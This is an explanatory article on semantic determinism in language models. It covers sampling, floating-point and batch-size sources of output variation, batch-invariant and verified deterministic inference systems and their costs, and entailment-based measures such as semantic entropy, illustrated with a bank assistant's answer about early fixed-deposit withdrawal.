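# Semantic determinism in AI systems: how far the meaning of a model's output can be made predictable

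## What the phrase asks of a language model

Semantic determinism is an informal name for the engineering goal of building AI systems in which the meaning of the output depends only on the meaning of the request and can be known in advance, even if the exact words vary. The phrase has no standard definition, and people use it and similar phrases for several properties that a system can have separately. Most of the discussion concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the agents that companies build on them. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and acting on the results.

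Suppose a bank puts a language model on its website as an assistant, and a customer asks, "Can I withdraw my fixed deposit early?" A fixed deposit is money left with a bank for an agreed term at an agreed interest rate. This bank allows early withdrawal for a charge of 1% of the amount withdrawn. It wants everyone who asks to learn that rule, whenever they ask and however they phrase the question. A printed notice would give every reader the same rule, but a language model may not, because of how it produces text.

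### How a language model writes

A language model reads and writes tokens, each a word or part of a word. As Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, sets out, software encodes the prompt as a sequence of integers, one for each token, from a fixed vocabulary, and decodes the output back into text at the end. For the sequence so far, the model computes a score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns these logits into probabilities for the next token:

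$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. The program picks one token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the computation until it picks a token that marks the end.

Suppose that only two tokens have any real chance of opening the bank's answer: "Yes", with a logit of 2, and "No", with a logit of 1. At a temperature of 1 the formula gives "Yes" a probability of 73%. At 2 the two probabilities move closer together and "Yes" falls to 62%; at 0.5 they move apart and it rises to 88%. As the temperature approaches zero, "Yes" approaches certainty. At exactly zero the formula would divide by zero, so software treats that setting as an instruction to skip the draw and take the top-scored token. This is greedy decoding, which Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic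 CHAOS*, write as

$$y_t = \arg\max_w \, p_\theta(w \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the request, $y_{<t}$ the tokens already written and $\theta$ the model's weights, the numbers that training has set. Other settings trim the list before the draw. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities together exceed p.

A single draw can settle a good deal. Once an answer begins with "No", every later probability takes that "No" as given, and the likely continuation is a fluent sentence about money that stays locked until the term ends. A 27% chance at the first token is then close to a 27% chance that the customer reads the wrong rule. (Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning first. That spreads the chance over many earlier draws without removing it.)

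The process consists of a fixed function that gives probabilities and a draw from them. Joshi and colleagues treat the function alone as the model. Its weights do not change after training, so in ideal arithmetic the same input always gives the same distribution. (On real hardware, small rounding differences can change the output even under greedy decoding.) Beckers counts the sampling process and the user's settings as part of the model, and therefore treats it as nondeterministic. Both describe the same machinery, so whether a language model is deterministic depends on what counts as part of the model.

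Many commercial models no longer let users set the temperature to zero, which many people still take as the recipe for determinism. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) tested fourteen commercial deployments, each a single model reached through one provider's service. Eight rejected a temperature of 0, and four others, all Google's, accepted the setting but ignored it. In its documentation for Gemini 3.6 Flash, Google tells developers to delete temperature, top-p and top-k from their requests, and *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* keeps that instruction. OpenAI made a similar change with its GPT-5 models. A user in the developer forum thread *GPT-5 models* quotes an error message that allows only the default temperature of 1.

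Google recommends replacing the old settings with a system instruction (standing text that applies to the whole conversation) that contains explicit rules, "to improve determinism". Such rules can make the right answer far more probable, but the model still samples its output at random, so "determinism" here can hardly mean identical text and comes closer to predictable meaning.

### What people mean by the words

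The closest thing to a definition of semantic determinism is in a blog post, Vegter's *The Four Facets of Determinism in Large Language Models*. Vegter distinguishes numerical determinism (the arithmetic gives the same numbers), computational determinism (the machine performs the same operations in the same order), syntactic determinism (the output has the same words) and semantic determinism, which concerns "the stability of meaning". Vegter's example is a request for a 100-word summary of the main human causes of climate change. Whatever the phrasing, the answers mention greenhouse gases, fossil fuels and deforestation.

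That is a loose standard. Two summaries can cover all three topics but differ on which matters most, and two answers about a fixed deposit can both mention a charge for early withdrawal, but one gives it as 1% and the other as 2%. Joshi and colleagues deliberately set an even looser standard. They argue against identical output as the default aim and prefer "semantic stability", in which safety, constraints and "coarse meaning" are preserved despite the randomness of sampling. Their definition covers both repeated queries and small changes to the query. These are separate problems for the bank, because an assistant can answer one wording of the question consistently and still get another wrong.

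Engineers usually want determinism for a practical reason, and the kind they need depends on that reason. Suzuki works on software that reads medical device documents and prepares a preliminary assessment for a human expert. Each assessment contains a label such as "Satisfied" or "Not satisfied", a short reason and quoted evidence. An auditor may later need to know whether a change to a document or a model altered an assessment. If assessments vary from run to run anyway, the auditor cannot tell from a single difference whether the change caused it.

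For one item, the model had to judge whether a study of a blood glucose meter had used at least two meters and at least ten measurements per glucose level for each meter. Given the same request five times in one day, Claude Opus 5.5 returned "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times. Across 70 such prompts and two days, twelve of the fourteen deployments changed at least one label. Suzuki scores these differences in a substance layer, which covers what the expert relies on (the label, the files and the passages cited), and a text layer, which covers the exact strings. Suzuki then built a system that reproduces the text byte for byte, the stricter of the two targets.

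Software engineering has an older definition of determinism, which arc42, a resource on software architecture, gives as the same externally observable behaviour under the same inputs and initial conditions. According to arc42, developers can make a whole system deterministic even when the model inside it is probabilistic. Companies that sell agents use the word more loosely. Kharrat, who directs product management for Salesforce's Agentforce, wants agents to "produce business outcomes that conform to deterministic constraints". Two different outcomes would meet that standard if both stayed within the constraints.

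Theorists use related terms in still other senses. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) treats an answer as determinate when the semantic constraints in the context force it, not when the decoder merely favours it. If the prompt includes the bank's rule, "1%" follows from it, but without the rule "1%" is at best a probable guess about banks. Determinacy in this sense is a property of the request and its context, so a model could still get a determinate answer wrong. *How to Tame Your LLM* (2025) describes apparent randomness in models as "deterministic navigation through a discrete landscape of semantic basins", which is a claim about the geometry of internal states. Even if that claim is right, it does not help a customer who reads "Yes" today and "No" tomorrow.

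### Five properties that come apart

A little notation helps to keep these uses apart. Seddik and Fard (2026), in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, introduce a map $\Phi$ that sends each output to the meaning it expresses. Two outputs $y$ and $y'$ are semantically equivalent when

$$\Phi(y) = \Phi(y').$$

Their example is the question "Is 13 prime, and why?" An answer that no integer from 2 to 12 divides 13 and an answer that 13 has no divisors but 1 and itself go to one meaning. "No. 13 is divisible by 3" goes to another. They also consider a second wording, "Determine whether 13 is a prime number and justify the answer", whose output can land on the same meaning as the first. (They built this to audit the internal states that some models use in place of written reasoning, but the definition does not depend on that purpose.)

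Write $x \sim x'$ when two requests mean the same in their context, and $Y_x$ for whatever the model outputs on request $x$ in a given run. The first half of semantic determinism is then

$$x \sim x' \;\Rightarrow\; \Phi(Y_x) = \Phi(Y_{x'}) \quad \text{on every run.}$$

Setting $x' = x$ gives the case of one request sent twice. The condition does not require the answer to be true or known beforehand. An assistant that replies "Please contact your branch" to everything satisfies it perfectly, so any real use must also require that requests which call for different answers get different answers. Suzuki checked for this in the byte-for-byte system. Of 20 questions that the system assessed for more than one device, 19 received different labels for different devices, so its consistency did not come from ignoring the documents.

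The table separates five properties, each with a failure by the bank's assistant.

| Property | What it requires | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | The same request and settings always yield the same string. | "Yes, for a 1% charge" on Monday; "You can, but it costs 1%" on Tuesday. |
| Repeat stability | The same request, run many times, yields answers that mean the same. | "Yes, for a 1% charge" on Monday; "No, not before the term ends" on Tuesday. |
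| Paraphrase invariance | Requests that mean the same yield answers that mean the same. | "Can I withdraw early?" always gets "Yes, for a 1% charge"; "Can I break my deposit before it matures?" always gets "No". |
| Truth | The answer agrees with the facts, which for the bank means its rule. | "Yes, free of charge", on every run and for every wording. |
| Predictability | An observer can say in advance, with known accuracy, what the system will output or which properties the output will have. | A customer who has moved abroad asks and gets "Yes, for a 1% charge". The answer is correct, but beforehand the bank's staff could only guess between that and "Please visit a branch". |

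The first failure matters mainly to an auditor who compares files. Meaning can stay the same when the wording changes, as it sometimes did in Suzuki's measurements. On one day, Gemini 3.8 Flash, accessed through Google's Gemini API, gave the same label, files, passages and quotations in all five runs of every prompt, but the wording of its reasons changed on 14 of the 70 prompts. Identical text nearly guarantees repeat stability, except when its meaning depends on the occasion. For example, "You can withdraw free of charge from tomorrow" refers to a different date on Monday than on Tuesday.

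Truth is the property least connected to determinism, although it is the one people most often expect determinism to deliver. Vegter, discussing hallucination (a model's production of plausible but false statements), notes that if the most probable answer is wrong, a deterministic model reliably repeats it. A function is deterministic when its output depends only on its input, so a function that returns the length of a list is deterministic and one that returns the current time is not. The programmer's essay *Nondeterminism's not the problem* argues that critics wrongly blame nondeterminism for models' mistakes. True answers can also differ in meaning. "Yes" and "Yes, for a 1% charge" are both true answers to the customer's question, but only the second warns of the cost. The bank needs a specification, a statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs that is precise enough to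 check. For this question, it might require the answer to say that early withdrawal is allowed and carries a 1% charge.

A deterministic process can still be unpredictable to an observer who doesn't know enough about it, as random-number generators show. Programs that need "random" numbers usually compute them by a fixed rule from a starting number, the seed. A toy version multiplies the current number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 16. From a seed of 7, it always gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5. Someone who has the rule and the seed can work out the next number, while someone who has neither sees what looks like noise. Generators built for cryptography are designed so that even a person who knows the rule cannot in practice do better than guess without the seed, although the sequence is just as deterministic.

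Language models can draw their tokens with such a generator. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system in which the seed and the decoding policy together make the token sequence reproducible. On two separate machines with the same type of chip, 10,000 runs matched exactly. If the engineer fixes the seed of the bank's assistant at 42 and the draw falls on "No", despite the 73% probability of "Yes", every customer who sends that exact request will read "No". The engineer could have found this out by running the model beforehand, but not from the seed alone. Such tests cover only the requests that someone has thought to run, and customers send new ones every day. Changing a word shifts the probabilities, so the same draws can pick different tokens.

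Conversely, an assistant that phrases its reply in a hundred ways but always states the 1% charge is random in its text and wholly predictable in the respect the bank cares about. Even with the 73% assistant, an observer can forecast the share of customers who will read "Yes", though not what any one customer will read. That may be enough for planning the call centre's workload, but it does little for a customer who reads "No".

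### Whether the outputs have a meaning at all

All of this assumes that a model's output has a meaning for $\Phi$ to return. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny this in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. Their first premise is that words have literal meaning on an occasion only if their producer has certain intentions, and their second is that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. They support the first premise with sentences such as "A bat is stuck in the window". They argue that whether a speaker has said something about an animal or about sports equipment depends on which she intended, even when her listeners naturally take it the other way. They extend the point from ambiguous words to all words, because a string of characters does not itself determine which language's conventions apply to it.

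To support the second premise, they describe how a model processes text. Tokens often do not match units of meaning, and "bat" enters the model as the same vector of numbers whether it means the animal or the club. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the later layers mix in the surrounding words and the vectors there do differ by context. They also offer a thought experiment that is harder to answer, in which a community writes exactly the same texts as English speakers but means wildly different things by them. Training on those texts would plausibly produce the same weights and outputs, so it is hard to see how anything inside the model could determine which meanings the outputs have.

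They also use the randomness of sampling as evidence. A human speaker may choose among many wordings, but they all express what she believes, whereas a model above zero temperature can give inconsistent answers to the same question. They in effect treat this failure of repeat stability as a sign that there is no intention behind the words. A model that never contradicted itself would weaken only this part of their argument.

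Other philosophers disagree at several points, and Søgaard (2025) describes their positions in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* He separates inferential semantics, the relations between pieces of text (buying a car implies buying a vehicle), from referential semantics, the relation between text and the world. Some philosophers think models have neither, and others think they have only inferential semantics. Among those who think models have both, some think reference comes from internal models that resemble the world in structure, and others think it comes from the chains of communication that link a model's words to earlier human use. A fifth view is that only chatbots trained on human feedback have referential semantics. Søgaard thinks that models have both kinds, and that internal structure and outside links both contribute. Part of his evidence is that researchers can extract bilingual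 dictionaries, without supervision, by matching models' internal representations of different languages. This would be hard to explain if models learned only syntax or inferential semantics.

An engineer can try to avoid the dispute by having $\Phi$ return the meaning that a competent reader takes from the text in its context. This suits the bank, which needs customers to come away with the right rule, whether or not its assistant means anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye leave room for this approach. On their account, people attribute meaning to outputs by treating them as if a competent speaker had produced them, and the result is "ersatz meaning". They accept that readers often gain knowledge this way, and they describe hallucinations as sentences that are false on their most natural interpretation. Ersatz meaning is enough to define all five properties. The definitions do not depend on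 whether the assistant has asserted anything or whether a customer who relies on it is relying on testimony, so both questions can stay open.

The move makes $\Phi$ depend on who is reading. "Early withdrawal carries a 1% charge" could mean 1% of the sum withdrawn, or one percentage point off the interest rate. On £10,000 withdrawn after six months, the first costs £100 and the second £50. With a human clerk, there is a fact about what she intended, and the customer can ask her. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, there is no such fact about the assistant, and a follow-up question only produces more text to interpret. The wording itself then has to rule out other readings, as "1% of the amount you withdraw" largely does for a competent reader.

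As Hattiangadi and Schoubye note, readers also assume that a text's producer is rational and cooperative, and they fill gaps from background knowledge. A bank employee who already knows the rule will read a vague answer as correct, and will mark two vague answers as equivalent when a customer would have understood them differently. Testing the assistant therefore requires judges who know about as much as the bank's customers do.

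## Producing identical text from identical input

A program can test for identical text by comparing two strings character by character, without judging what they mean. Identical text is also the only one of the five properties that engineers can now guarantee, within limits. Greedy decoding isn't enough to guarantee it, because the logits shift slightly from run to run, which sometimes changes which token has the top score.

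### Why greedy decoding still varies

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. As a result, the order of an addition can change its result. Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gives an extreme example in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025):

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

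On the left, the computer has to store a number with 21 digits before the decimal point and one after it. The usual format keeps about 16 digits, so the 0.1 is lost, and subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0. On the right, the two large numbers cancel before the 0.1 is added, so the result is 0.1. He also added eight numbers whose true sum is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

Each logit is the result of many long sums. Models usually run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so these sums involve a lot of rounding, and the result can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Horace He argues that this order does not depend on which core of a GPU, the type of chip that runs most models, finishes first, although that is a common explanation for why two runs of the same request differ. He repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000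 times on a GPU and got the same bits every time. The operations that language models use to generate text do not add numbers in order of arrival, so a server that received exactly the same set of requests again would give exactly the same answers.

To keep the chip busy, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch, whose size changes with traffic. The small GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up their work differently for different batch sizes. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers, $a, b, c, d$. If the row is alone in its batch, the kernel splits it between two processors and computes $(a+b)+(c+d)$. If the batch has four rows, there is enough work for each processor to take whole rows, and it adds each row from left to right. If the numbers are $10^{20}$, $0$, $-10^{20}$ and $0.1$, the row sums to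 0 when alone, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding when added to $-10^{20}$. In the larger batch, it sums to 0.1. In the same way, a bank customer's question gets slightly different logits depending on how many other people are using the server, although no information passes between them.

Most of these differences have no effect on the text. If "Yes" has a logit of 2 and "No" a logit of 1, rounding is very unlikely to reverse their order, but it can when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two greedy answers to the same question diverge. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The gap in the first run corresponds to a difference of about 0.125 between the two logits. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart, so for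 logits of that size a single rounding step is enough to close the gap.

Once two runs differ by a token, they are continuing different texts. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 350 requests to a small Llama model one at a time, then sent them again under changing load. The two versions of an answer commonly matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch, most pairs had almost no further run of matching tokens.

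### How far the answers drift

Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero, with each answer running for 1,000 tokens. This produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words that introduce Feynman's birthplace. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so this first difference in wording would not give a reader a false belief.

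Yuan and colleagues found more consequential changes when they ran four small models with greedy decoding in 12 settings, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, writes out long reasoning before it answers. Its accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the settings in BF16, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. In FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer rounding, both figures were zero.

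The 9.15-point deviation amounts to fewer than three problems, because each problem is worth 3.3 points. It was also the worst case. The two models that answer without long reasoning varied by less than 2 points on the same test. On MATH500, a benchmark of 500 problems, the reasoning model's accuracy varied by about 1 point in BF16, even though more than 90% of its answers diverged somewhere in their wording. Much of the divergence must therefore have left the final answer unchanged, or changed it in ways that cancelled out across problems.

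Finer rounding makes flips rarer but does not fix the order of addition, and 2.2% of the MATH500 answers still diverged in FP32. It also roughly doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues offer a compromise, LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and computes in 32. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverge. (They attribute the changing order to the scheduling of threads on the GPU, and He quotes a sentence of theirs as an example of the explanation he rejects. Their measurements do not depend on it, since batch size, GPU count and GPU type can each change the order without any help from chance.)

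Customers of commercial services see the same instability. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Atıl and colleagues, who repeated requests to hosted models under nominally deterministic settings. Every model they tested produced varying outputs, and on some tasks the gap between the best and worst possible results across the runs reached 70%.

### Keeping the order of addition fixed

The remedy He proposes is to write batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. For the row of four, such a kernel would always compute $(a+b)+(c+d)$, even in a large batch, where splitting the sum adds work without any benefit. Three operations in a standard language model needed such kernels: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, which combines information from earlier tokens.

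Attention was the hardest part. An ordinary kernel might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250, then use a different number of pieces when the load changes. He fixed the piece size at 256 tokens, which gives three pieces of 256 and one of 232. The boundaries then stay in the same place however many tokens the server is processing. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

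Two widely used open-source programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, soon added modes based on this work. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version that also works above temperature zero. SGLang computes each request's random numbers from a seed supplied by the user, so the same request with the same seed gets the same numbers regardless of what else is in the batch. In one test of 50 trials, the ordinary mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode produced one.

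Every later change to the kernels must preserve the guarantee, and AI agents now write many kernels. Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, found that 19 of 83 published AI-written kernels that process batches were not batch-invariant. Developers normally accept such a kernel if it is fast and matches a reference result within a small tolerance, but a kernel can pass both tests even if its output depends on the batch. When Bao and colleagues added an exact comparison across batches and an analysis of the source code to the agents' workflow, the share of batch-invariant kernels rose from 67.6% to 91.9%, and the kernels kept most of their speed.

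### A definition and a proof

Batch size is only one of the things that vary on a server. The server first processes the prompt (prefill) and then generates the answer one token at a time (decoding). It may process a long prompt whole or in chunks. It also caches intermediate results for earlier tokens and may reuse them when a new prompt begins the same way as an old one. Each of these choices can change which kernel runs or the order in which numbers are added.

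Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, give a definition of determinism that covers the whole system. They first fix a configuration: the model's weights, the number formats, and everything about the hardware and software that can affect the values. For each token of an answer, the system emits a record with two parts, the exact bits of the logits and the token chosen. Write $\mathrm{view}_r(T)$ for the sequence of records belonging to request $r$ in an execution $T$, leaving out all other requests. The system is deterministic if, for any two executions $T_1$ and $T_2$ in that configuration and any two requests $r_1$ and $r_2$ with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state (which includes the state of the random-number generator),

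$$\mathrm{view}_{r_1}(T_1) \preceq \mathrm{view}_{r_2}(T_2) \quad\text{or}\quad \mathrm{view}_{r_2}(T_2) \preceq \mathrm{view}_{r_1}(T_1).$$

The symbol $\preceq$ means "is a prefix of". It is needed because one execution may be further along than the other when they are compared. Every bit must agree up to the point both have reached. This is stricter than requiring identical text, since logits can differ in their last bits without changing any token.

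Qin and colleagues then tested vLLM, SGLang and their own system, Vosti, against this standard. They prompted two small models with random token sequences, choosing lengths likely to provoke differences. FA3 and Triton are two implementations of attention. Each cell gives the number of exact matches for Llama3.1-8B, then for Gemma3-4B.

| System and mode | Batch size (of 296) | Chunked prompt (of 90) | Prefill against decoding (of 384) | Cache reuse (of 14) |
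|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 177 / 70 | 49 / 0 | 53 / 5 | 3 / 3 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FA3 | 296 / 193 | 90 / 0 | 384 / 5 | 14 / 11 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 296 / 242 | 90 / 0 | 384 / 192 | 14 / 13 |
| SGLang, default | 156 / 81 | 50 / 42 | 59 / 5 | 4 / 2 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | 296 / 206 | 90 / 70 | 384 / 5 | 14 / 10 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 296 / 256 | 90 / 70 | 3 / 3 | 13 / 9 |
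| Vosti | 296 / 296 | 90 / 90 | 384 / 384 | 14 / 14 |

On Llama, three of the four special modes matched everywhere. On Gemma, all four failed in every column, including the batch-size column. Some of these failures occur because Gemma uses attention over a limited window of recent tokens. Whether FA3 applies the window's limit depends on the length of the longest text in the batch, so one user's long document can change the arithmetic for everyone else. Qin and colleagues do not call these results bugs, since the modes may still serve their intended purpose. But an engineer who switches on a "deterministic" mode needs to check it with the model and settings that the company will use.

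Tests cover only the cases someone has tried, so Qin and colleagues also wrote a proof in two layers. One layer concerns the engine, the part of Vosti that schedules requests and manages the cache. It treats each GPU operation as an unknown function whose result for a request depends only on that request's own input, and shows that every cached value equals what the system would get by recomputing it. Each set of logits therefore depends only on the prompt and the tokens generated so far. Two identical requests start with the same logits and sampler state, so they choose the same first token. Their histories are then still identical at the next step, and the same argument applies to every later token. A program called Verus checks this reasoning.

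The other layer justifies the assumption about GPU operations. An analyser translates each kernel into a simpler form and compares two runs of that form, for example one on a request alone and one on the same request in a batch. It uses Z3, an automated logic solver, to prove that both runs carry out the same operations in the same order on the values that matter. Vosti makes this provable by using one fixed set of kernels and never tuning them to the load.

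The proof for the engine is about 65,000 lines long, compared with 14,000 for the engine. It assumes, among other things, that the compiler, the GPU and the analyser's own translation are correct. It covers only a single GPU and excludes mixture-of-experts models, a common type of large model in which each token passes through only some of the network. In testing, Vosti matched on all 5,488 comparisons across seven models.

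### What identical text costs

The published costs range from almost nothing to most of a server's capacity.

| Method | Source | Reported figure | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch-invariant kernels | Thinking Machines Lab | 61.5% more time (42 seconds against 26) | vLLM's default mode |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | LMSYS | 34% more time on average | SGLang's default mode |
| LLM-42 | Gond and colleagues | 911 tokens a second against 931, with one request in 11 deterministic | SGLang's default mode |
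| CoRun | Zhao and colleagues | 15% to 324% more throughput | vLLM's batch-invariant mode |
| EigenAI | *EigenAI* | 1.8% more time | NVIDIA's standard matrix library |
| Vosti | Qin and colleagues | 1.36 to 3.19 times the decoding throughput | vLLM's batch-invariant modes |

The reported slowdowns differ partly because some are measured as added time and others as lost throughput. LMSYS's 34% increase in time is equivalent to a 26% loss of throughput, which is within the 24% to 36% range that Gond and colleagues measured for SGLang's deterministic mode.

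The choice of comparison matters more. The figures for CoRun and Vosti are gains over another deterministic system, vLLM's batch-invariant mode, which Zhao and colleagues found loses up to 74% of the default throughput. Vosti beats that mode at decoding but is slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and both programs' default modes. EigenAI's 1.8% slowdown is biased low, because the company measured it with batches of eight requests on an engine built from llama.cpp, whose main matrix kernels already add in a fixed order. A busy server that handles hundreds of requests at once could probably lose much more speed. EigenAI also varied the batch size by only 20% when it tested for identical output.

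LLM-42 generates tokens in the ordinary, fast way and then replays them through the model in groups of a fixed size, which fixes the order of addition. If a replayed token differs from the original, the system discards the original and everything after it, keeps the replayed token and continues from there. Customers who need identical text see only checked tokens. Other requests skip the check, which gives LLM-42 a large advantage over SGLang in mixed traffic. When one request in 11 needed determinism, SGLang had to run the whole batch in its slow mode, and throughput fell from 931 tokens a second to 415.

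CoRun keeps the batch size constant instead. It processes each prompt alone, and during decoding it fills any empty places in the batch with dummy entries, up to 256 in the tests. The ordinary fast kernels then nearly all add in the same order every time. This works well when the server is full. With a single real request, padding beyond 64 places made CoRun slower than the batch-invariant kernels it was meant to beat. (Its own test of determinism was short, at 32 prompts per model and no more than eight tokens each. But it compared exact log-probabilities as well as tokens, so it could catch rounding differences long before they changed the text.)

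The two teams disagree about how fast LLM-42 is when every request has to be deterministic. Gond and colleagues found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in all but one of their offline workloads, while Zhao and colleagues, who used other models and a different baseline, found it slower than both CoRun and vLLM's batch-invariant mode. Zhao and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the overhead of frequent checks. They also found that LLM-42 discarded 18% of its tokens on an 8-billion-parameter model and 45% on a mixture-of-experts model. LLM-42 looks like the better fit for the bank, whose website is busy at noon and quiet at night, but a laboratory that runs one large evaluation overnight would do better with CoRun.

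### What identical text is good for

LMSYS recommends its deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Suppose a bank customer complains that the bank's AI assistant told her she could not withdraw her deposit. If the bank has logged the full prompt, the seed and the configuration, an engineer can replay the request and get the same answer, token for token. The engineer can then change one thing at a time to find the cause. Without bitwise determinism, the engineer may never reproduce the faulty answer.

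Replay also allows one party to check another. *EigenAI* describes a scheme in which the company running a model publishes a signed record of each request and output. Anyone who doubts an output can have independent verifiers rerun the request and compare the bytes. A single honest rerun is enough to expose a substituted model or an altered answer, though a match shows only that the declared model produced the output. The rerun must use the same type of chip, because none of the outputs matched bit for bit between NVIDIA's A100 and H100 GPUs.

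The third use is in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely. The simplest methods assume that the model in training wrote the answers itself. In practice, one program generates the answers and another does the training, and they round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the scores collapsed partway through training. Making the two programs produce bit-for-bit identical probabilities prevented the collapse, as did a standard statistical correction for the mismatch.

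None of these uses requires the answer to be true. Qin and colleagues say that their definition is not one of correctness, and an engine that outputs only zeros would satisfy it.

The guarantee also applies only when the two prompts are equal, token for token. If one customer types "Can I withdraw my fixed deposit early?" and another leaves out the word "fixed", the guarantee does not cover whether their answers match, so a proof of determinism does not establish paraphrase invariance. Only testing can show how often models change their answers over such small differences. Even customers who type the same words may not send equal prompts, because software often adds text to them. If the bank's system inserts the date and the customer's name, customers with different names never send equal prompts, and the same customer's prompt changes every day.

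## Keeping the same meaning across repeated runs

Repeat stability means that the same request always gets answers with the same meaning. It is harder to test than identical text because an engineer must first decide which answers count as having the same meaning. The engineer can then measure how much the meaning varies across a batch of answers.

### When two answers mean the same

The usual test of whether two answers mean the same thing is entailment in both directions. One text entails another if the other must be true whenever the first is. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, treat two answers as equivalent when each entails the other in the context of the question. The context matters because an answer like "1%" entails nothing on its own. As a reply to "What does early withdrawal cost?", it entails "Early withdrawal costs 1%", and the full sentence entails it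 in turn. A small language model trained to recognise entailment takes the question with both answers and labels each direction "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction". Its results matched the researchers' own hand labels 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on another.

Two answers fail this test when one is more specific than the other, and logic alone can't settle whether the difference matters. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. One answer said 1998 and two said 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program counted two meanings and flagged a likely error, although the answers did not conflict. "Yes" and "Yes, for a 1% charge" are related in the same way, but the bank would want the program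 to separate them because the shorter answer omits the charge.

In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser test, which merges two answers if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This test would have merged the two dates. It can also put conflicting answers in the same cluster, because the clustering program saves time by comparing each new answer with only one member of each existing cluster. If that member is "Yes", then "Yes, for a 1% charge" and "Yes, for a 2% charge" can both join the cluster, since each entails "Yes".

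Caveats cause similar trouble. Extending "Yes, for a 1% charge" with "and the money arrives in two days" only adds information, so the result behaves like any more specific answer. But "except in the first month" limits the original answer. A customer in her first month would get opposite advice from the versions with and without that exception, so neither entails the other.

Comparing each answer with only one member per cluster is safe only if equivalence is transitive, meaning that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. Strict two-way entailment has this property, but a judge that tolerates small differences does not. It might accept "1%" and "about 1%" as the same, then "about 1%" and "1% or a little more", then "1% or a little more" and "up to 2%". On a £10,000 withdrawal, the first answer means a charge of £100 and the last allows one of £200. The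 clusters then depend on the order in which the program reads the answers.

The bank can avoid most of these problems by listing the details that matter, such as whether the customer may withdraw and what it costs. Two answers then count as the same if they agree on every item in the list.

### Measuring the spread

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, puts a number on the spread. The program samples several answers to one request, groups them by meaning, adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and computes the entropy of the result. If $s$ is an answer, $c$ a cluster of answers that share a meaning and $x$ the request, then

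$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x), \qquad \mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x).$$

The result is in nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. It is zero if every answer has the same meaning, and $\ln n$ if the answers are spread evenly over $n$ meanings.

Suppose the bank's engineer sends the fixed-deposit question ten times and gets ten differently worded answers. Six give the 1% charge, three say there is no charge, and one says the customer cannot withdraw at all.

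| Meaning | Answers | Share $p$ | $-p \ln p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed, 1% charge | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Allowed, no charge | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Not allowed | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

If the program treated each string as a separate outcome, every answer would have a share of 0.1 and the entropy would be $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats. That is the maximum for ten answers, and the entropy would be the same if all ten gave the correct rule in different words. The entropy over meanings, 0.90 nats, corresponds to about two and a half equally likely meanings, since $e^{0.90} \approx 2.5$.
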